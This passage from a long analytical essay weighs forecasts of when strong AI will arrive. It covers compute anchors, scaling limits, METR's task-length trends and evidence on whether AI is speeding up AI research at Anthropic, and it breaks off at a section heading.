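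| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 270 billion times | 9.7 years | 16.4 years |

Astral Codex Ten notes that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium horizon barely changes Cotra's median. This makes the median look more reliable than it is, because nobody knows which anchor is right. The blog also argues that the short horizon is already ruled out, since today's models can do tasks much longer than a few seconds and are not strong AI. But Cotra's horizon describes how soon training corrects the model, not how long a task the model can do afterwards. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do a job lasting hours, short-horizon training has carried over to longer work, as the short-horizon anchor requires.

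### How long computation can keep growing

The later dates in the table assume that growth continues at the same rate for years. At 15-fold growth, reaching the evolution anchor would take about six million times as much raw computation as today's largest run, in addition to the gain from better algorithms.

Money would run short long before that. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, computation grows fivefold a year, and the price of each operation falls by a third a year. The cost of the largest run then rises about 3.3-fold a year, to $123 billion after four years and $1.4 trillion after six. The four-year figure already exceeds the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in by July 2026. The growth could continue only if revenue or investment rose almost as fast.

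The supply of chips and electricity also limits how large training runs can get. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, reports in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that xAI trained its Grok 4 model on 200,000 graphics chips. If computing power per run grew fivefold a year and each year's chips were 50% faster than the last year's, a run of the same length would need about 25 million chips after four years. Ord also calculates that a run a million times larger than Grok 4's would use five years of the world's electricity production, which implies that Grok 4's run used about 1/200,000 of one year's production. At fivefold annual growth with no gain in efficiency, a run would use 1% of the world's annual electricity after less than five years. More efficient chips would postpone that by a year or two.

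Additional training text is harder to obtain than additional chips. If builders divide extra computation evenly between a larger model and more training text, the amount of text has to grow as the square root of the computation. In the 2.8-year example, raw computation rises about 90-fold, so they would need nine or ten times as much text. They can reuse text, generate it with other models, or train on something else, but none of these is certain to work as well as new human writing. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that growth in computation would start slowing around 2029.

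### Ord's case for a slowdown

Ord expects trouble sooner because the source of recent progress has changed. Until about 2024, most of it came from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. He says gains from scaling up pre-training have stalled. Companies turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. They also let finished models produce more reasoning text before answering, which takes more computation each time a model is used.

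Using more computation to answer questions improves scores much more efficiently than using more for reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times as much computation for answering raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Ord calculates that the same improvement from reinforcement learning takes 10,000 times as much computation. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training computation as its predecessor. Ord estimates that a comparable improvement would now take about a million times as much computation for reinforcement learning.

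Companies could afford the early gains from reinforcement learning because they had been spending almost nothing on it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. That leaves longer answers as the main route to better results, and companies have to pay for those every time a customer asks something, rather than once, as with training.

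In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion in February, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought companies still had room for one or two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, and that new data centres would help. He also expected test scores to hide some of the slowdown, because many tests ignore what an answer costs and reinforcement learning works best on the kind of checkable problem that tests contain.

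His estimates rest mostly on one company's charts for a few tests. A better training method could change them, but it would have to be far better. Even if algorithms tripled in efficiency every year, a millionfold gain from algorithms alone would take more than twelve years. The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't contradict his forecast, because he expected little slowing that year. He also acknowledged in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that somebody might find a new kind of scaling.

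A slowdown of this sort would delay strong AI without ruling it out. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin (2026) that his median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was 2038. He meant AI capable of taking over the world and of making science and technology advance at least twice as fast. He could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

### Whether more of the same could be enough

All of these calculations assume the first premise, that enough computation would produce strong AI with methods broadly like today's. Many researchers doubt it. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, reported a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. Those respondents could still have expected AGI soon if they thought someone would invent other approaches.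 The result also depends on what respondents counted as "current". Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning had been on the market for only about six months, and a respondent could have considered them either a current approach or a new one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thought Cotra's method was wrong from the start. He distrusted the anchors and doubted that computation could stand in for ideas. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page of quotations from Astral Codex Ten, includes his challenge to play Go at a professional level using only the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Cotra assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, which makes ten years of progress worth about 14 times the computation (1.3¹⁰). On that assumption the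 challenge should be achievable, but Yudkowsky thought it plainly was not.

Part of that objection is about the rate of progress. At a tripling every year, ten years of progress are equivalent to about 59,000 times as much computation, which makes that part much weaker. The rest of the objection remains, because some discoveries may have no equivalent in computation. Yudkowsky expected such a discovery to overturn the forecast and bring strong AI before 2050. Astral Codex Ten judges that none had come by 2026, but that he was right to expect earlier dates, because existing methods improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

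Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to language models in particular. He argues that a system trained on text has too little contact with the physical world to form a good model of it, and that a small child takes in as much data through the eyes as the largest models do from text. He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one word at a time. If every word carries a 0.1% chance of an error that the model cannot recover from, the chance that an answer stays sound is

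0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% after 1,000 words

and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model never notices and repairs a mistake. Reasoning models often do, and the lengthening tasks that models complete are hard to explain if errors build up in this way. The argument about the physical world is less affected by this evidence, and it matters most for definitions of strong AI that include physical work.

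François Chollet questions whether high test scores show intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. A model that has practised on millions of similar problems may score well with very little intelligence in this sense. He designed ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, so that every puzzle follows a new rule and practice helps as little as possible. Ord's data from October 2025 show that several of OpenAI's reasoning models followed a common trend on the first version of ARC, in which scores rise from 20% to 80% as computation per answer increases 100-fold. Such scores are evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have memorised. But a system that needs 100 times the computation to find a rule is not very efficient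 at finding it, which counts against its intelligence under Chollet's definition.

Recent results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with a low limit on what current methods can do. AI has solved open problems, whose solutions could not have been in its training text. Ord was impressed when AI disproved a famous conjecture in geometry by connecting two areas of mathematics that people had not known were related. But he told Wiblin that a mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking and sometimes create a new theory, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. He was not convinced that AI could do either.

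Progress on tests is least informative about a model's ability to learn on the job. Its parameters normally stay fixed in use, so the model begins each new task with the same trained abilities, however many similar tasks it has done. It can keep notes, but an employee usually learns more in a year than notes could hold. Ord compares even a newly trained superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate, who could be hired for any entry-level job but not to run Apple. He guesses that the system would need six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten that time by pooling their experience, but they would still have to wait for some of the events they needed to learn from.

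Cotra's long-horizon anchor was partly an attempt to estimate how much computing power it would take to train this missing ability. The estimate is so high because she supposed that builders might have to train a model on many examples of mastering a skill over months. By 2022 she thought the first transformative systems could do without the ability, because a model might speed up AI research while still learning inefficiently. If she is right, AI could automate its own development without continual learning, though a system that lacked it would still not meet the stricter definitions of strong AI.

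### A proof that it cannot be done

Iris van Rooij and colleagues went much further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claimed to have proved that no practical amount of computation could produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. If the proof is correct, the first premise is false and all of Cotra's anchors are irrelevant.

The proof concerns a learner that receives examples of situations and of how people respond to them. It has to find a program of limited size that responds as a person might, at least somewhat more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues show that any fast method that always succeeded at this could be used to solve another problem, which computer scientists have already shown to be extremely hard. That problem is to distinguish data that a short program can predict perfectly from data that no short program can predict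 better than chance. Since nearly all experts believe that no fast method exists for such hard problems, they conclude that there is no fast method of learning human-like behaviour either. The time needed would grow so quickly with the complexity of the situations that no realistic computer could keep up.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the argument, if sound, would also prove that no machine could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but neural networks learned to do that years ago.

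He argues that the mistake is the step from all possible data to human data. The general problem is hard because a method has to cope with every set of examples that a computer could generate efficiently, including sets in which the pattern is almost impossible to find. Human behaviour is only one source of examples and may be much easier to learn than the worst of them, so the difficulty of the general problem does not show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

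Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Its defenders would need to define "human-like" precisely, so that they could show that human data in particular are hard to learn from. They would also have to account for every learning system's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. A network for images, for example, may treat neighbouring dots as related, which makes photographs far easier to learn than random dots. A proof about learning in general may not apply to a system whose tendencies suit its data. Nobody has shown that the tendencies of today's networks suit every part of human thought, so his reply refutes the proof of impossibility but does not show that enough computation would succeed.

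## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can finish

A forecaster can track what AI systems already do and extend the trend, instead of guessing how much computation strong AI needs. Ordinary test scores are poorly suited to this because models soon reach the top of any one test, and the harder test that replaces it has a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem by measuring how long each task takes a skilled person, which put easy and hard tests on one scale.

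The method comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR found that the time an expert needs to complete a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. It suggested that models often have the knowledge for each step of a long task but struggle to carry out the steps in sequence.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, whom it hires to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. The shortest tasks are fragments of programming that take a second or so, and the longest take many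 hours.

METR then gives an AI model the same tasks, along with tools for running code, and lets it try each one six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check for cheating. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve can be written as

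p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of *t*, so going from 1 hour to 2 is the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose the best fit for some model is *h* = 60 minutes and *b* = 1. Its chance of completing a 15-minute task is

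1 ÷ (1 + 15 ÷ 60) = 80%

and its chance of completing a four-hour task is

1 ÷ (1 + 240 ÷ 60) = 20%

The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. These horizons measure task difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In three years the 50% horizon of the leading models rose from a few minutes to about two working days. METR (2026) published the figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 in January, along with its current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. In March it corrected an error in its curve-fitting, so the later figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and *METR Benchmarking* (Metavert) gives the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

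| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
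| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. One extra success among those 5 changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest, so the lengths of these tasks are uncertain.

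Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles differ mainly in which years and which tasks they cover.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days, the usual "7 months" | 3.6 times | METR's full series from 2019 |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | Models since 2023, on the current tasks |
| 4 to 4.5 months | 6 to 8 times | Judgement of two AI Futures Project forecasters, April 2026 |
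| 3.6 months | 10 times | METR's update of November 2026, as the press reported it |
| 89 days | 17 times | Models since 2024, on the current tasks |

The 89-day figure is the least secure, because it comes from only part of a group of 14 models and METR gives no confidence interval for it. Some of the apparent acceleration also comes from the change of tasks. Switching to the new set lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) took account of the new tasks and three newer models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

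*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, extended METR's measurements to a new set of much longer tasks. As with the old tasks, the times people need to finish them are estimates. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

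### From two days to a year

A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours. To get there from a horizon of 16 hours takes

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) = log₂ 125 ≈ 7 doublings

At four months each, seven doublings take 28 months, and at seven months each they take 49. From the 80% horizon, which was about 3 hours for the same model, the distance is longer:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 3) ≈ 9.4 doublings

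The dates below count from May 2026, when METR published both figures.

| Starting point | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 20 months: January 2028 | 28 months: September 2028 | 49 months: June 2030 |
| 3 hours at 80% success | 27 months: August 2028 | 38 months: mid-2029 | 66 months: late 2031 |

The November figures give a similar answer. Going from a 40-hour week to 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, that gives May 2028.

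These dates fall within four years of one another, and all are earlier than the dates of 2042 to 2050 in the large expert surveys. But a forecaster who treats them as dates for strong AI must assume that the trend will continue, that the tasks resemble real work, that success at the chosen rate is good enough, and that an AI with a one-year horizon would be strong AI.

### Whether the trend will continue

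METR reports that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Growth had still not slowed by its November update. But a trend can look exponential until shortly before it levels off, so the good fit so far is weak evidence that growth will still be exponential in 2028.

Ord's argument that reinforcement learning is running out of cheap gains is a specific reason to expect a slowdown. Its effect on the date would be moderate unless progress almost stopped. If the horizon doubled three more times at four-month intervals and then took seven months for each of the other four, it would reach 2,000 hours after

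3 × 4 + 4 × 7 = 40 months

which is September 2029, a year later than in the table. The rate could also rise. Lifland and colleagues say that people disagree strongly about whether each doubling should need less extra effective compute than the one before, and that this can change the predictions vastly. One reason to think so is that a person who can manage a five-year project can probably manage a ten-year one, while going from five minutes to ten may call for new skills.

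### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are easier to define than most paid work. Each is self-contained, comes with clear instructions, and has a result that software can score. METR warns that the models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR also bases task lengths on how long a newcomer would take. A two-hour task is one that a freelancer new to the project could do in two hours, and a regular member of staff might need far less time.

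For its November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

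On the same day, the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared the benchmark trend with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own researchers' use of AI. He found that AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment because some failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests and from faulty tools.

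Naam then estimated what the benchmark trend implies for models of this strength. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, and a rule of thumb that five points on it double the 80% horizon. This gave roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its published figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its published figure. The scenario in *AI 2027* was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than either trend predicts, so the gap is widening. The evidence for this widening comes from OpenAI alone, because Google has published figures for only one period. He made little use of data from Anthropic, which has released less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found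 most informative.

Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses, so an hour at OpenAI could correspond to as many as ten of METR's hours. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gaps are about 3 and 4 times, and closing them would take seven or eight months if the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every four months. Without that adjustment, it would take 20 or 21 months. A gap of constant size only postpones the dates in the table.

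A gap that keeps growing would weaken the forecast much more, and OpenAI's figures leave it unclear whether the gap is growing. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to the middle of each range converts these rates into rough time horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
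| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In real research work at OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents finish 50% of the time has roughly followed the benchmark trend, but the length they finish 80% of the time has hardly changed, as Naam says. The agents became much better at sometimes finishing long jobs and only slightly more dependable on short ones. The 80% values are less certain because they are far below the task lengths used in the fit, although the October value agrees with Naam's. Researchers may also have given the agents harder jobs as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

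The choice between these two rates affects the forecast more than anything in the earlier table. If OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled every five months, it would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030. If the 80% horizon doubled every 19 months, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 2047.

### How often the AI has to succeed

A success rate of 50% is useful when people can check the result cheaply and discard the failures. A programmer with a good set of tests can let an agent try a repair three times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

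1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

An AI's repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help only with the mixed third, so even unlimited retries would leave about a third of the tasks unfinished.

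Work that is hard to check, or in which one error could do serious harm, needs much higher reliability. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. If METR's curve for the model held up to 99% success, its 99% horizon would be about four minutes. METR has not tried to measure this. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and almost none could be faulty, since even a perfect model would score only 98% if 2% of the tasks were impossible. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. OpenAI's figures are a reason to doubt that this also holds for everyday work.

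### Whether a one-year horizon would be strong AI

The 2,000-hour target is a convention. Kokotajlo used to require an 80% horizon of three years for an Automated Coder, the earliest of the AI Futures Project's milestones. He cut this to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which saves about six months at his rate. Lifland and colleagues call the uncertainty about the target a huge weakness of the method, and they doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

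Very long tasks are also hard to define. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A real year-long task has parts that depend on one another, such as repairing a system in which each fix exposes a new fault. Most year-long jobs also involve colleagues, changing instructions and skills learned along the way, which a self-contained test leaves out. A model could therefore reach 2,000 hours on METR's scale and still be unable to replace an employee for a year.

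Strong AI would also have to do most intellectual work, while METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than software's is ten doublings behind, which would take 40 months to make up if horizons double every four months and almost six years if they double every seven. Success rates also vary widely within AI research, where OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the code that runs finished models.

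For these reasons the trend is better evidence about coding than about strong AI, and even about coding, forecasters who use it disagree widely. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published separate forecasts for an Automated Coder, assuming development as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. By then they had added two other methods, which extrapolate company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, but they share much of the same model, so their agreement only modestly supports the time-horizon forecast.

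## Whether AI that does AI research shortens the wait

The trends in computing power and task length come mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research. If AI now does a growing share of it, progress could speed up, and forecasts that extend the old trends would give dates that are too late. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

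An intelligence explosion does not follow from Good's premises, though he considered it beyond question. Each machine is better at design than the one before, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. If difficulty rises faster than ability, progress slows. Good's argument starts with a machine that outdoes everyone at everything, but AI could speed up research long before that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company handing over a growing share of its AI development to AI. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says that Anthropic has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

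### How strong the feedback has to be

The modern form of the argument depends on one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when researchers double the total effort ever put into improving the software. Software efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power. To double it once, researchers must multiply the total effort by 2^(1/r).

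Now suppose that AI does all the research. Each time efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research in a year. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, total effort has to grow 1.59-fold for each doubling, but the AI works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.59 ÷ 2 = 0.79 times as long as the last one and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, total effort has to grow 2.69-fold, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

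| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 2.2 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years |

Taken literally, the first row implies infinitely many doublings within two and a half years. No real software could improve without limit, so *r* would have to fall at some point, and nobody knows how many doublings would happen before then.

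Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, a mild acceleration. At 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long, and at 3.6 it takes 0.6 times as long. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), found a value of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Such estimates come from the history of a field, where research effort is hard to count and usually grew alongside computing power, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress.

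### Experiments as the limit

The formula treats research as if it consisted only of thought. AI researchers also have to run experiments, often by training smaller models, and these take computing power and time. Suppose that half the time a project takes goes into thinking and coding and the other half into waiting for experiments. An AI that does the first half ten times faster cuts the total to

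0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 = 0.55

of what it was, which makes the project 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed.

The limit is less strict than this suggests, because a better researcher needs fewer experiments. An AI that picked the most promising idea out of ten could skip nine runs, and more efficient software would reduce the computing power each remaining run needs. However, some improvements show up only in very large models, and an experiment on one of those uses a large share of a company's computers no matter how skilled the researcher is.

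AI can also ease the limit indirectly by earning money. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold when he wrote in 2026. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips for the next models. This loop is slower than the one in software, because companies have to build data centres and wait for chips.

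### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from the AI companies themselves. METR obtained unusual access to one of them, Anthropic, for an assessment published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

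METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

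The result depends heavily on which models are included. Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October and which outsiders cannot test.

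Other choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw two possible reasons for the drop. The index may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep and put the lower figure nearer the truth. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case the higher figure may be nearer. METR also noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster.

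The scores may not reflect ordinary research work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that software or a language model can grade. Naam found that OpenAI's agents had become only slightly more dependable in everyday research, which supports METR's caution, though the finding concerns a different company.

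### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It based this figure partly on its confidence that training computation, the most obvious alternative cause, had not begun to grow faster. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI doubling the pace. Staff said that AI mostly helped people with their research and made few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

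METR thought causes other than AI's help had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Earlier accelerations certainly had other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which people had developed. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered whether the jump in Anthropic's index with Claude Mythos Preview came from the model's unusually large size. If so, progress might slow once computation returned to its trend. METR's data count against this explanation for the year as a whole. But a one-off improvement in training methods could have a similar effect, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish it from help by AI.

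Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed parts of it, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR concluded publicly that it saw no significant limit on progress over the next 12 months from algorithms, computing power, experiments or data. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

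Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic's own analysis of its pace would follow in the coming weeks.

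Anthropic had already been more cautious in public than in private. It said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just below double the pace, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above double plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further after the November assessment and said the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

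### What researchers say and what experiments find

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than its test scores suggest. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain does not necessarily speed up the whole company. For example, an engineer who writes code faster may spend the time saved waiting for the same experiments.

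Such impressions can be very inaccurate. In a controlled experiment in early 2025, METR had experienced programmers do some of their tasks with AI and others without it. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a later study, METR (2026) found that programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gains could be much larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most may have been missing from the experiment. Both studies predate the models behind Anthropic's recent figures.

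Surveys give higher numbers, but the answers depend on the question. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it worthwhile to do minor tasks that nobody bothered with before. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026. Even if they exaggerated, they may be right that the gain grew.

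Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test of such claims. If the gain is fourfold, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who work without AI but do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Mythos was worth that much.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have risen eightfold. But Kwa (2026) calculated that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. His result holds only if the new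 code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Others at METR disagreed with him.

### From METR's estimate to a date

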